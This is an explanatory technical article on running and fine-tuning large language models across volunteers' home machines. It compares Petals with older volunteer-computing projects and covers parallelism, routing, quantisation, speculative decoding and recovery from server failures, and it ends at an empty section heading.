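# Volunteer Computing for Large Neural Networks: Petals and Training over Home Internet Connections

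## Volunteer computing and what a large neural network demands of it

Volunteer computing uses private computers, lent by their owners, for jobs that would otherwise need a supercomputer. Petals, which researchers from Yandex, Hugging Face and several universities released in 2022, does this with large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. A Petals user runs a small program, the client, which turns a prompt into lists of numbers, sends them over the internet through a chain of other people's machines, and uses the result to choose the next piece of text. A Petals volunteer runs a server, a computer whose graphics processor (GPU) holds a few consecutive slices of the model and applies them to the numbers it receives. For BLOOM, the 176-billion-parameter model that Petals first served, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (*PETALS*, 2022) asked volunteers for a GPU with at least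 8 GB of memory and a 100 Mbit/s connection. A user needed 12 GB of ordinary memory and, for simple text generation, no GPU. One person can be both user and volunteer. The changing set of machines that together run or train one model is called a swarm. Anyone who lends a machine to a swarm is a contributor, and a volunteer is an unpaid contributor.

Ryabinin and Gusev proposed Learning@home, a scheme for training one network on thousands of home PCs (*Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, 2020). Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues then trained a language model with 40 real participants (*Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*, 2021). Petals followed in 2022, mainly for running models that were already trained. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a public run in 2025 trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters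 (the learned numbers that make up a model) with its layers spread over many machines. In 2026, the open Pluralis-8B run trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026), and another open run trained one of 72 billion (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each contributor to the larger run was expected to provide at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre GPUs, which no household owns.

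### Work that divides cleanly

SETI@home, which began in May 1999, searched radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. According to *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a program split each recording into 256 narrow frequency bands and cut each band into 107-second stretches, called work units. Neighbouring units overlapped by about 20 seconds. The longest signals of interest lasted about 13 seconds, so the overlap ensured that every signal fell entirely within at least one unit. A home computer could therefore analyse its unit without data from the others. About a million people took part at the peak.

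The ratio of computing time to download time matters as much as the independence of the units. A unit was roughly half a megabyte of raw samples, which a modern home connection delivers in a fraction of a second. The median run took about nine minutes on a Windows PC with an NVIDIA GPU, and more than two hours on a PC's main processor. If a volunteer switched off the machine halfway, the project lost only that unit's work and could reassign it. It could also send the same unit to two computers and accept the results only if they agreed.

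Protein simulation is harder to split into independent units, because the position of every atom at one moment depends on the moment before. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) describes how Folding@home, founded in 2000, solved this. Its researchers found algorithms that replace one very long simulation with many short, independent ones, whose results they combine into a statistical map of the shapes a protein takes. A volunteer's machine contacts the project's servers only at the start and end of a unit, which are tens of minutes to a few days apart. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the project grew from about 30,000 devices to over a million in less than three months. Its peak of 1.01 exaFLOPS (about a billion billion arithmetic operations a second) was five times that of Summit, then the fastest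 conventional supercomputer.

Most such projects run on BOINC, software whose development began at Berkeley in 2002. In *BOINC*, the software's creator, Anderson (2019), recommends volunteer computing for large streams of jobs where the rate of completion matters more than the speed of any one job. He considers it a poor fit for jobs that need extreme amounts of memory or send a great deal of data for each unit of computing. A large neural network does both. Some machine learning does suit volunteer computing. Volunteers for MLC@Home train many small models independently, and volunteers for Leela Chess Zero play practice games from which a central server then trains the model. Neither project divides the work of a single network among volunteers' machines.

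### Inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first converts each token into a long list of numbers and then passes the lists through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block uses an operation called attention to mix in information from earlier tokens, then transforms the result by multiplying it with the block's own parameters. The numbers that one block passes to the next are called activations. One trip through the whole stack, from the input tokens to a prediction of the next token, is called a forward pass.

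A block cannot start until the block below it has finished, and the model cannot process a new token until it has chosen that token with a complete forward pass. BLOOM has 70 blocks, so a 100-token reply takes 7,000 block computations in sequence. Nobody has an equivalent of Folding@home's trick here, because the hundredth word of a reply makes sense only as a continuation of the first ninety-nine.

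Each block also needs results from all the earlier tokens. The machine that runs the block stores them in an attention cache to avoid recomputing them. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) calculate that the cache for a 2,048-token text on a model the size of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020) takes 9.6 GB, more than the whole memory of the smallest GPU that Petals accepts. The cache is also lost if the machine goes offline, so an interruption partway through a reply destroys stored results that a work unit not yet started would not have.

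Training adds more steps that depend on one another. After a forward pass over a batch of text, the software measures the error between the model's predictions and the tokens that really came next. In the backward pass, it works through the blocks in reverse order and computes the gradients, which describe how a small change in each parameter would have affected the error. An optimizer step uses the gradients to adjust the parameters, and the next batch starts from the adjusted model. The Covenant-72B run went through more than 110,000 such steps. Diskin and colleagues point out that training a single model has no natural way to restart a failed job, because the model may have changed by the time a late result arrives.

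Memory is the other difficulty. A GPU computes quickly only on numbers in its own memory, and BLOOM's parameters, at two bytes each, take up 352 GB, which would fill 44 GPUs with 8 GB each. Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, reduces this to 22 GPUs if each parameter takes one byte. A person with a single GPU can instead use offloading, which keeps the model in main memory or on disk and copies its layers to the GPU each time they are needed. But every new token requires every layer, so the computer has to copy the entire model for each token. Borzunov and colleagues estimated in 2022 that BLOOM would take at least 5.5 seconds per token from the fastest main memory and 22 seconds from the fastest disk. Offloading is still reasonable for bulk jobs, where the GPU can process many texts each time a layer is loaded, but it is too slow for conversation, which is largely why Petals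 exists.

Sending activations between machines can be quicker than loading parameters because activations are much smaller. For one token in a model of GPT-3's size, they take up 24 KB, which a line with a bandwidth of 100 Mbit/s carries in about two milliseconds. Bandwidth is the number of bits a link can carry each second. Round-trip time is how long a message and its reply take to travel between two machines, however short the message. Between continents it commonly exceeds 100 milliseconds, and more bandwidth does little to shorten it. Round-trip time is therefore the main network delay when a swarm generates text one token at a time. Training sends activations for thousands of tokens together, so bandwidth becomes a bottleneck too.

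### Three ways to divide the work

Take a model of four blocks, A, B, C and D, and two machines. There are three basic ways to share the work:

- Data parallelism: machine 1 holds A-B-C-D and reads one batch of text; machine 2 holds A-B-C-D and reads another; the two then combine their gradients.
- Pipeline parallelism: text → machine 1 (A-B) → machine 2 (C-D) → prediction.
- Tensor parallelism: machine 1 holds the left half of every block and machine 2 the right half; the two exchange partial results after A, after B, after C and after D.

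In data parallelism, the machines work independently for most of each step, but each must store the whole model and exchange gradients with the others at the end. The gradients of an 8.6-billion-parameter model, at four bytes each, take up 34 GB, and the standard method of averaging them moves roughly twice that over each participant's link. Avraham and colleagues estimate that one such exchange takes tens of minutes on a home upload link of a few hundred Mbit/s. In a data centre, the whole step takes less than a second.

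Pipeline parallelism removes the memory limit because each machine holds only its own stage, a run of consecutive blocks. Machines transfer data across each stage boundary once in each direction. In training, these transfers still amount to hundreds of megabits for each small slice of a batch, so a home connection needs compression to keep up. The pipeline also stops if the only machine with blocks C and D leaves, so a swarm should have several machines, called replicas, for each stage.

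Tensor parallelism suits the internet worst, because the machines must exchange data after every block. If a swarm ran BLOOM this way, with only one exchange per block and 50 milliseconds for a message to cross the network, the 70 blocks would add 3.5 seconds of waiting per token, not counting the arithmetic. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM in a pipeline of three servers in 2023, with the same delay and a 100 Mbit/s link, and measured 1.23 tokens a second, or about 0.8 seconds per token. More bandwidth would not shorten the tensor-parallel wait, which comes from the distance between machines.

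Data centres use all three kinds of parallelism at once and match each to a suitable link. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its 405-billion-parameter model, describes 16,384 GPUs in 128 data-parallel groups. Each group forms a pipeline of 16 positions, and the 8 GPUs at each position split every block there by tensor parallelism. Those 8 are normally in one server, where links carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, compared with tens of gigabytes between servers. Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, drops tensor parallelism between machines and redesigns the other two for slow links.

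### What a data centre takes for granted

According to Avraham and colleagues, centralised training, meaning training on one operator's machines, is designed around three assumptions: the network is fast and its layout never changes, the chips are identical, and the operator owns a stable set of machines. None of these assumptions holds for home machines.

Inside a data centre, a message takes a few microseconds and links carry hundreds of gigabits a second. Home links carry hundreds of megabits a second at best, with round trips of tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so bandwidth is about a thousand times lower and delay at least ten thousand times higher. Many home and university machines also sit behind firewalls or address-sharing routers that block incoming connections. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, conclude that a simple network of direct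 links between participants is unrealistic under such conditions, so they have every machine connect to a central cloud server, much as BOINC does. That conclusion may be too pessimistic for smaller swarms. In Petals' test across Europe and North America, four of the 14 servers worked from behind firewalls by passing their traffic through a relay.

Identical chips finish each training step at the same time. When a gaming card from 2018 joins a current data-centre GPU in a synchronous run, the faster chip sits idle until the slower one is done. Network differences can cause even longer delays, and Diskin and colleagues report that a single participant with low bandwidth can slow a conventional system by orders of magnitude. Luo and colleagues note that combining gradients from chips with different number formats can also introduce silent errors. Data centres do not always have uniform hardware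 either, and the Ohio Supercomputer Center runs three generations of NVIDIA GPU side by side.

The assumption of stable machines needs the most care, because machines in large data centres fail often. During 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. One broken GPU could force the entire job to restart. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training and needed major manual intervention only three times. To limit the disruption, Meta saved copies of the model (checkpoints) often, detected faults and restarted from the last copy. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the same routine on a smaller scale, with 60 GPU servers training a 65-billion-parameter model and four more in reserve to replace any that failed.

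The routine works because the operator owns the reserve and the remaining machines stay put while the job reloads, but a swarm can't count on either. Pluralis-8B recorded 607 departures in 40 days, or about one every hour and a half, from a pool of only 330 contributors' machines. Meta's interruptions were much rarer, even though it used as many as 16,384 GPUs. If every departure halted the run and made every machine reload a checkpoint over a home connection, the run would spend much of its time reloading. Systems for home machines therefore have to keep computing through churn, the joining and leaving of machines.

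### How machines find one another

A SETI@home volunteer needed only the address of the project's server, which handed out all the work. Some swarms also rely on a central coordinator. Petals instead uses a distributed hash table, a shared table of keys and values that no single machine maintains. A key might stand for block 37 of BLOOM, and its value would list the servers that currently hold that block.

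The board is split among the participants' machines. A fixed mathematical rule turns each key into a number, and the machines whose identification numbers are closest to it store the notice. Anyone who knows the rule can work out where a notice should be, and no machine needs the addresses of all the others. Ryabinin and Gusev give the general guarantee that each of *N* machines keeps track of about log *N* others and can find any key in about log *N* requests. For a million machines, log *N* is about twenty. Each request leads to a machine closer to the right place, and the board stays usable if a few machines are lost. Petals follows Kademlia, the most widespread version of this design, which the file-sharing network BitTorrent also uses.

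Each Petals server periodically posts a notice on the board listing which blocks it holds and how fast it can process them. A new volunteer's machine reads these notices, looks for the stretch of blocks where the swarm is slowest, and loads it. Servers send activations directly to the machines that need them, not through the board.

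## How Petals splits a model and generates text

In Petals, the servers hold a model's transformer blocks and the client holds the layers before and after them. For BLOOM, the client holds a single embedding table, with a row of 14,336 numbers for each of the 250,880 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The table has 3.6 billion parameters, about 2 per cent of the model, and fits in the main memory of most modern laptops. At each step, the client uses the table to turn a token into numbers and to choose the next token from the model's final output.

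### The path of one token

Suppose a user types a prompt of five tokens, and three servers hold BLOOM's 70 blocks between them. Generation then runs like this:

1. The client searches for a chain of servers that together cover blocks 1 to 70 in order, and opens a session with each of them.
2. It looks up the five rows in its embedding table and sends them to the server that holds the first blocks.
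3. That server runs its blocks on the five lists of numbers, stores the attention results in its cache and passes on the activations from its last block. The next server does the same with those activations, and so on up to block 70.
4. The client multiplies the final activations by the embedding table, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, for example the likeliest.
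5. The client looks up the row for the new token and sends that row alone through the same chain, until the reply is complete.

The chain normally stays the same for the whole reply because its servers hold the attention caches. If a server goes offline, the client can rebuild that server's cache on another server from saved copies of the inputs.

Generating *t* tokens through *n* servers takes on the order of *n* × *t* rounds of communication. A 100-token reply from three servers needs about 300 sequential rounds. Borzunov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that training on a text of the same length needs only about *n* rounds in each direction, because the whole text exists in advance and can be sent to each server in one message.

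Each round sends little data, though. One token's activations in BLOOM are 14,336 numbers, or about 29 KB at two bytes each, and Petals compresses them to half that. Without the attention caches, the client would have to resend the whole text for every new token, and a 1,000-token reply would move about 500,000 sets of activations through each server instead of 1,000. The prompt is the one large message, but the client sends it only once. A 100-token prompt is about 1.4 MB after compression and takes roughly a tenth of a second on each 100 Mbit/s link.

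Messages can take two routes between servers. In the simplest version of the algorithm, each server returns its output to the client, which saves a copy and forwards it to the next server. Borzunov and colleagues recommend a shortcut in which each server sends its output to the client and the next server at the same time. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Petals as sending all traffic through the client. The difference matters on long links. If every message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, each token processed by three servers needs six trips (300 milliseconds) when the client relays everything and four trips (200 milliseconds) with direct forwarding.

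### Choosing the chain

A popular model may have several servers for each block, with different GPUs and at different distances, so the client has to choose among many possible chains. Petals treats this as a shortest-path problem, like finding the quickest route on a road map. The points on the map are positions in the model, and each server offers a road from the first block it would run to the last. The length of the road is the time that the server would take:

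time at a server = round-trip time to the client + number of blocks × computing time per block

The client reads the servers' computing speeds from the shared table and pings the servers to measure round-trip times. The time per token is the sum of the computing and round-trip times over the chain. Sun and colleagues checked a formula of this form against Petals running BLOOM. They found that computing time grew linearly with the number of blocks and hardly changed when a server handled several requests at once, as long as the requests all fit in GPU memory.

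The client has to compare whole chains of servers, because the best server for a stretch of blocks depends on the rest of the chain. Suppose two servers each hold blocks 1 to 35. One is 20 milliseconds away and needs 10 milliseconds per block, for a total of 370 milliseconds. The other is 150 milliseconds away but needs only 5 milliseconds per block, so it is faster, with a total of 325. If another server has already run the first 15 blocks, only 20 remain, and the nearer server becomes the faster one, at 220 milliseconds against 250.

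The first version of Petals, in 2022, chose a chain of servers using beam search, which extends a few promising partial chains and drops the rest. The 2023 version uses D* Lite, which repairs an existing shortest path when part of the network changes instead of searching again from scratch. The client runs it in the background so it can quickly find a new route when a server leaves.

### Fitting more blocks on each GPU

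Each extra server adds a round trip, so the surest way to speed up a chain is to shorten it. According to Borzunov and colleagues, a gaming GPU such as the RTX 3070 is fast enough to run one step of BLOOM in under a second, but it has only 8 GB of memory. The counts of 44 such GPUs at two bytes per parameter and 22 at one byte are minimums that assume parameters fill the memory completely. A BLOOM block takes about 2.5 GB at one byte per parameter, so an 8 GB card holds at most three whole blocks, and all 70 blocks need 24 cards.

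Petals halves the length of the chain by storing about 99.9 per cent of the values in 8 bits and keeping the remaining 0.1 per cent, the unusually large ones, in 16. In the 2022 tests this barely affected quality. BLOOM's average score on three language benchmarks was 70.1 with 16 bits and 70.3 with 8, and the score of OPT-175B, Meta's model of about the same size, went from 75.3 to 74.9. Speed fell by only about 5 per cent for a single text on eight A100 data-centre GPUs. Borzunov and colleagues call the slowdown negligible for larger batches, but they measured 5 to 6 per cent there too.

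Petals compresses Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, to 4 bits per parameter, or about 35 GB in total. Three T4 GPUs with 16 GB each can then hold it.

Petals also compresses the activations to shorten the messages. It cuts each list of numbers into short stretches and rounds the numbers in each stretch to 8 bits, using a separate scale for each stretch so that a very large value reduces the precision only of its neighbours. This halves the traffic, and Borzunov and colleagues saw no noticeable effect on the text. Compression saves little time during generation, because the messages are already small, but it matters much more when a client sends thousands of tokens at once.

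### Speed against offloading

Offloading BLOOM takes 5.5 seconds per token at best, because the whole model must be copied to the GPU once for each token. At one byte per parameter, BLOOM takes up 176 GB, or 1,408 gigabits, and the fastest connection between main memory and a GPU that Borzunov and colleagues considered carries 256 gigabits a second. Since 1,408 / 256 = 5.5, the computer can produce at most 0.18 tokens a second, even if the GPU computes instantly, and half that if two GPUs share the connection. DeepSpeed, a widely used package, managed only 0.0495 tokens a second on an A100, or about 20 seconds per token.

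Borzunov and colleagues published their comparisons in 2022 and 2023, using models and GPUs of that time. The table gives tokens per second for each client generating a 128-token sequence over 100 Mbit/s links, with simulated round-trip times. The last column gives the measured speed of offloading on one GPU of the same kind.

| Model and servers | Clients at once | Under 5 ms | 100 ms | Offloading |
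|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B), three T4s | 1 | 2.29 | 1.57 | 0.139 |
| BLOOM (176B), three A100s | 1 | 1.66 | 1.23 | 0.0495 |
| BLOOM, ten RTX 3090s | 10 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 0.0427 |
| BLOOM, 12 virtual servers | 1 | 1.24 | 0.57 | – |

The row with ten RTX 3090s is the fairest test because it compares ten people pooling their GPUs with the same ten people working alone. Even with a 100-millisecond round trip and everyone generating text at once, each person got about eight times the speed of offloading, and about 25 times on a fast local network.

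The most realistic test used 14 servers with five kinds of GPU, in homes and university labs across Europe and North America, on connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s. One client generated 0.83 tokens a second, and 0.79 when the sequence was 2,048 tokens long. That is more than four times the theoretical limit for offloading, but at well under one word per second it is slow for conversation. Three A100s in one machine generated 2.46 tokens a second.

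In the same figures, longer round trips slowed generation much more than lower bandwidth did. With three A100s and a short round trip, cutting the links from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s reduced the speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens a second. Raising the round-trip time to 100 milliseconds then reduced it to 1.23. This increased the time per token from 602 to 813 milliseconds, or by about 70 milliseconds for each of the three servers. With 12 virtual servers, which the researchers made by partitioning A100s, the longer round trip reduced the speed from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens a second. The time per token rose from 806 to 1,754 milliseconds, an increase of 79 milliseconds for each server.

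Both results fall between the 54 to 67 milliseconds per server expected with direct forwarding and the 100 milliseconds expected if everything is relayed through the client. Borzunov and colleagues do not break the delay down, so the reason is unclear. If 70 to 80 milliseconds per server holds for longer chains, a chain of 22 small GPUs would add more than 1.5 seconds of delay per token, and a chain of 44 more than 3 seconds. Quantisation helps in practice because it shortens the chain.

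Generation slows further when users compete for the same servers. In the test with ten clients and ten RTX 3090s, the longer round trips added about two seconds per token, or 200 milliseconds per server. Distance alone can't explain that much delay, so requests were probably queuing. In a milder case from 2022, eight clients sharing 12 servers each lost about 20 per cent of their speed.

Offloading is competitive with a swarm on large batches. With 64 texts of 128 tokens, offloading loads each layer once for all 8,192 tokens, whereas a swarm has to send the activations for all of them over every link. These take up about 117 MB even after compression, which takes more than nine seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. In the 2023 tests with batches of this size, Petals ran BLOOM on three A100s at 253.6 tokens a second over fast links, compared with 152.4 for offloading on one A100. With 100 Mbit/s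 links and a 100-millisecond round trip, Petals fell to 112.2, slower than offloading. For the ten people with RTX 3090s on 100 Mbit/s links, offloading processed 109.3 tokens a second each, compared with 28.1 or less through the swarm.

Even over fast links, Petals beats offloading only when three GPUs running Petals are compared with one GPU that offloads. The 2022 paper gives a theoretical limit of 325 tokens a second for three A100s that each offload separately, which is more than Petals achieved with the same three GPUs. Someone classifying a million documents with a very large model has little reason to use a swarm, unless their computer lacks the main memory to hold the model.

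### Fine-tuning on other people's servers

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further for a particular task. Adjusting all of BLOOM's parameters with Adam, a standard optimizer, would take almost 3 TB of GPU memory. In a shared swarm, it would also change the model for everyone else. Petals avoids both problems by supporting only methods that leave the original parameters on the servers unchanged and train a small number of extra parameters, which the client owns.

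In soft prompt tuning, for example, the extra parameters are a few invented "tokens", lists of numbers that correspond to no real word and that the client places in front of every text. To train a classifier this way, the client sends a batch of these texts through a chain of servers. It feeds the final activations to its own small classification layer, measures the error, and sends gradients back through the same servers in reverse order. Each server calculates how the error depends on the activations it received and returns the result without changing its own parameters. Once the gradients return, the client updates the invented tokens and the classification layer.

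Any number of users can train on the same servers without interfering with each other. Training needs no attention cache on the servers, so if a server fails during a pass, the client repeats the pass. The client can also split a batch across several servers in parallel. Users can share the parameters they have trained on the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models. They can also read the activations between blocks or insert their own modules there, which most commercial interfaces to large models did not allow.

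Training is slow even in good conditions. With three A100s, links of 1 Gbit/s, 32 texts of 128 tokens and 16 invented tokens, Petals processed 272.6 tokens a second in the forward pass and 82.8 in the backward pass, so one training step on those 4,096 tokens of text takes about a minute. A client without a GPU is good enough for classification because it does little of the arithmetic itself. For text prediction, the client must multiply the activations of every token in the batch by the full embedding table, and Borzunov and colleagues found that a client without a GPU was then five to ten times slower.

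### Faster inference since Petals

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to reduce the delay in several ways. The most direct is speculative decoding, which can produce more than one token per trip through the chain. *Distributed LLM Inference via Communication-Efficient Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the standard form. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, one at a time. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single forward pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. If it accepts them all, it adds one more token of its own. The acceptance rule ensures that the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

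In a swarm, the client can run the draft model locally, so that only the check has to cross the network. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, give a simple estimate of the gain. Let *N* be the number of machines, *t₀* the computing time per token, *t₁* the delay on each link and *k* the number of tokens that each check accepts. Then the time for *k* tokens is

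- without speculation: *k* × (*t₀* + (*N* − 1) × *t₁*)
- with speculation: *k* × *t₀* + (*N* − 1) × *t₁*

With four machines, 20 milliseconds of computing, 80 milliseconds of delay and four accepted tokens, the time falls from 1,040 to 320 milliseconds. The estimate leaves out the time to draft the guesses and to check the ones that fail.

Song and colleagues measured speedups of up to 2.56 times on a programming benchmark and 2.59 times on a mathematics benchmark. They ran models of 8 billion parameters on data-centre GPUs, each with enough memory (80 GB) to hold the whole model, over a 100 Gbit/s network, so their tests provide little evidence about performance over home connections. Their method also relaxes the check for tokens that it classes as unimportant, so its output is not guaranteed to match the large model's.

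Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, found much smaller gains over a real internet link. A local RTX 3090 ran the first two and last two blocks of a 7-billion-parameter model, and a rented A100 about 80 milliseconds away ran the other 28. The system used lookahead decoding, which needs no draft model because it collects guesses from sequences that the large model produces along the way. The best setting raised the speed from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens a second. Each trip yielded only about 1.2 tokens on average. Lookahead made generation 27 per cent faster in one setting for program code, which is repetitive, but slightly slower for creative writing and structured text.

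Speculation can also backfire when bandwidth is low, because the servers have to pass on activations for every guess, including the ones that fail. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, work out the bandwidth below which it stops being worthwhile. Leaving out computing time, their formula reduces to

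break-even bandwidth = *B* × (*N* − *a*) × *D* / ((*a* − 1) × *t*)

Here *B* is the number of texts in a batch, *N* the number of guesses per text, *a* the number of tokens gained per trip, *D* the size of one token's activations and *t* the delay per link. The top line is the extra data and the bottom line is the waiting time saved. With 20 guesses, three tokens gained, a delay of 100 milliseconds and 13 KB per token (roughly the size for a 30-billion-parameter Llama model), a single text needs about 9 Mbit/s, which almost any home connection can provide. A batch of 32 needs about 283 Mbit/s, which is more than many home connections can upload.

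Their measurements with batches of 32 are consistent with this. They tested BloomBee, an extension of Petals that discards unpromising guesses after the first server. Even so, speculation raised throughput only on a 45 Gbit/s network, from 104 to 117 tokens a second. It made almost no difference at 500 Mbit/s, and at 250 Mbit/s it lowered throughput from 95 to 75. BloomBee therefore switches speculation off on slow links. The calculation is much more favorable for one person chatting through a swarm, but Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee for bulk work and did not test that case.

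On slow links, most of BloomBee's gains come from keeping the GPUs busy. It splits a batch into smaller pieces, so that a server can compute one piece while the previous one is still travelling. At 20 Mbit/s this raised throughput by 39.5 per cent, and adding lossless compression brought the gain over Petals to 76.3 per cent. BloomBee can also move attention caches to main memory, which frees GPU memory for more blocks. In one test, a small amount of this offloading cut the chain from three GPUs to two and raised throughput by 21.6 per cent at 20 Mbit/s. On real internet links between California, New Jersey and Canada, the margin was narrower, with BloomBee generating 108 tokens a second and Petals 89. Those totals cover 32 texts at once, so each text grew by about three tokens a second.

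Choosing better chains may speed up inference more than speculation does. Sun and colleagues showed that placing blocks on servers and choosing chains together is NP-hard even with a single client, which means that no known method finds the best answer quickly in every case. They also found that GPU memory is usually the bottleneck. By their estimate, an A100 with 53 BLOOM blocks and a 100 Mbit/s link could compute and send enough tokens for more than 80 sessions, but its memory can hold the attention caches for only 21, even with short texts. Their method sets aside room for the caches before it decides how many blocks each server should hold, and its routing counts the time a request would wait for free memory. In experiments and simulations, it cut inference time by 60 to 80 per cent compared with Petals' own rules. That is a larger gain than speculation achieved on Cunningham's real link,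 and it requires no change to the model.

*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also plans placement and routing together. Where possible, it uses chains with few servers and keeps each chain within one region. It picks a route for each request using speed measurements that the machines update every second or two. Its throughput was up to 3.6 times that of HexGen, an earlier system, and 1.58 times on average. The tests did not include Petals, and they used seven gaming GPUs in data centres with an average delay of 10 milliseconds, far less than between continents.

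Network delay can outweigh the time saved by reusing cached work. In *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network*, Nair and Saini (2026) simulated four machines, each with a complete small model, and sent each request to whichever machine had already cached the opening of the prompt, which saves recomputing it. With a 2-millisecond network delay, the average request took 0.310 seconds, compared with 0.323 when caches were ignored. With a 200-millisecond delay, it took 0.785 seconds, more than twice as long as ignoring the caches. Delay also depends on how traffic is routed. Cunningham rented two GPUs in Texas and could reach one directly in 80 to 100 milliseconds, but the other provider sent all traffic through Virginia, which raised the delay to 200 to 400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens a second. Petals servers that sit behind firewalls and depend on relays risk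 a similar slowdown.

Cunningham expects delay to matter less for larger models, because computing time grows with the model while the round trip stays the same. In his tests, the network took 64 per cent of each step for the 7-billion-parameter model. He estimates that for a model of 405 billion parameters, the remote GPU's computing time would exceed the round trip. This reasoning applies to one powerful remote machine, whereas in a volunteer swarm a larger model also needs more servers, and each adds another round trip.

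Mixture-of-experts models worsen the balance between computing and communication. Part of each block in such a model consists of several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, has eight experts per block and uses two. This reduces the arithmetic, but the servers still have to store every expert, and the activations sent between blocks are no smaller. A swarm would therefore need about as many servers as for an ordinary model of the same total size, with less computing to do between round trips. Chen and colleagues ran Mixtral across four GPUs and found that communication dominated there too. Splitting the batch into smaller pieces raised Mixtral's throughput by 11.4 per cent at 20 Mbit/s, compared with 39.5 per cent for the 30-billion-parameter Llama model.

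## How Petals copes when machines fail or leave

Petals runs each reply through a chain of servers, and the chain breaks if any of them leaves before the last token, so longer chains fail more often. If each server has a 1 per cent chance of leaving during a reply, a chain of 44 loses at least one server in about 36 per cent of replies, and a chain of 22 in about 20 per cent. Quantisation shortens BLOOM's chain from 44 servers to 22, which makes the model more reliable as well as faster. The client still needs a way to finish a reply when a server leaves.

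When a server goes offline, its parameters are easy to replace because other servers usually hold the same blocks. Its attention cache is harder to replace because no other server has a copy. The cache contains two lists of numbers per block for every token so far. BLOOM's caches for a 2,048-token text total about 8.2 GB, so a server with a third of the blocks holds about 2.7 GB. A replacement server with an empty cache would process the next token as if no text came before it.

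### Restarting and recomputing

The simplest remedy is to restart the reply with a new chain. That works for short replies, but during a long one, another server may fail before the second attempt finishes. With four servers, a 1,024-token text needs 4,096 successful messages. If one message in 1,000 fails, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.999^4096, or about 1.7 per cent, so the client needs about 60 attempts on average. If one in 100 fails, the chance of success is roughly one in a billion billion.

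The other remedy is not to use attention caches, so that only the current token is lost when a server fails. The client then has to resend the whole text for each new token, so the total traffic for *t* tokens and *n* servers is on the order of *n* × *t*². The total computation is on the order of *t*³, because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, which takes on the order of *t*² operations per pass, and generating *t* tokens takes *t* passes. Borzunov and colleagues found in 2023 that, for short texts, working without caches can still be faster than keeping them in main memory or on disk.

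### Two caches

Petals keeps two records of each reply. The servers keep their attention caches, and the client keeps a copy of the activations that went into each stage, which here means the run of blocks on one server. Any server with the same blocks can rebuild the lost cache from those inputs. When a server fails, recovery runs like this:

1. The client closes its session with the failed server and leaves that server out of further searches.
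2. It works out which blocks are missing and looks for the fastest chain that covers them. This may be one server or several.
3. It sends the replacement all the saved inputs for that stage in a single message. The replacement runs its blocks on them, as it would on a prompt, and fills its attention cache in the process.
4. If the replacement covers only some of the missing blocks, the client saves its outputs and sends them to the next replacement, which does the same.
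5. The client puts the replacements into the chain and sends them the token that the failed server never processed.

If a replacement fails too, the client searches again for the blocks that are still missing. The surviving servers have nothing to redo, because their caches are still valid. Since version 1.1.3, users can limit the number of retries. Before that, a client kept trying indefinitely, according to *Releases*, the release notes from BigScience, the research collaboration behind BLOOM and Petals.

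The client's copy is small because it contains one list of numbers per token for each stage, whereas a server stores two lists per token for every block. With three servers and 2,048 tokens, the copy takes about 176 MB at two bytes per number, compared with 8.2 GB for the attention caches.

The traffic depends on how often servers fail. The table shows how many sets of activations servers receive, where one set is one token's numbers at one stage. The example uses BLOOM with three servers, 1,000 tokens and compressed activations.

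| Failures | Sets of activations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | *n* × *t* | 3,000 (43 MB) |
| One server, near the end | *n* × *t* + *t* | 4,000 (57 MB) |
| Every server, after every token | about *n* × *t*² / 2 | 1.5 million (21.5 GB) |

A single failure adds at most one message of about 14 MB, which takes a little over a second to send at 100 Mbit/s. If every server failed after every token, the method would do the same work as generation without caches, which is the best possible in that case.

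Early versions of Petals sent all activations through the client because the client needs a copy of every input. In version 2.0.0, BigScience let servers send activations directly to each other. The client and the next server can compare checksums, short codes calculated from the data, to confirm that they received the same numbers.

Data centres lose attention caches too. *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing systems either restart the interrupted requests or restore the caches from copies on a neighbouring machine. According to *GhostServe* (2026), copies of whole caches can take up hundreds of gigabytes of main memory for texts of a million tokens. It proposes a lighter backup based on erasure codes, which add extra data so that a system can reconstruct a lost piece. Petals stores much less than a full copy, but the replacement server has to repeat the computation.

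### The failure-rate experiment

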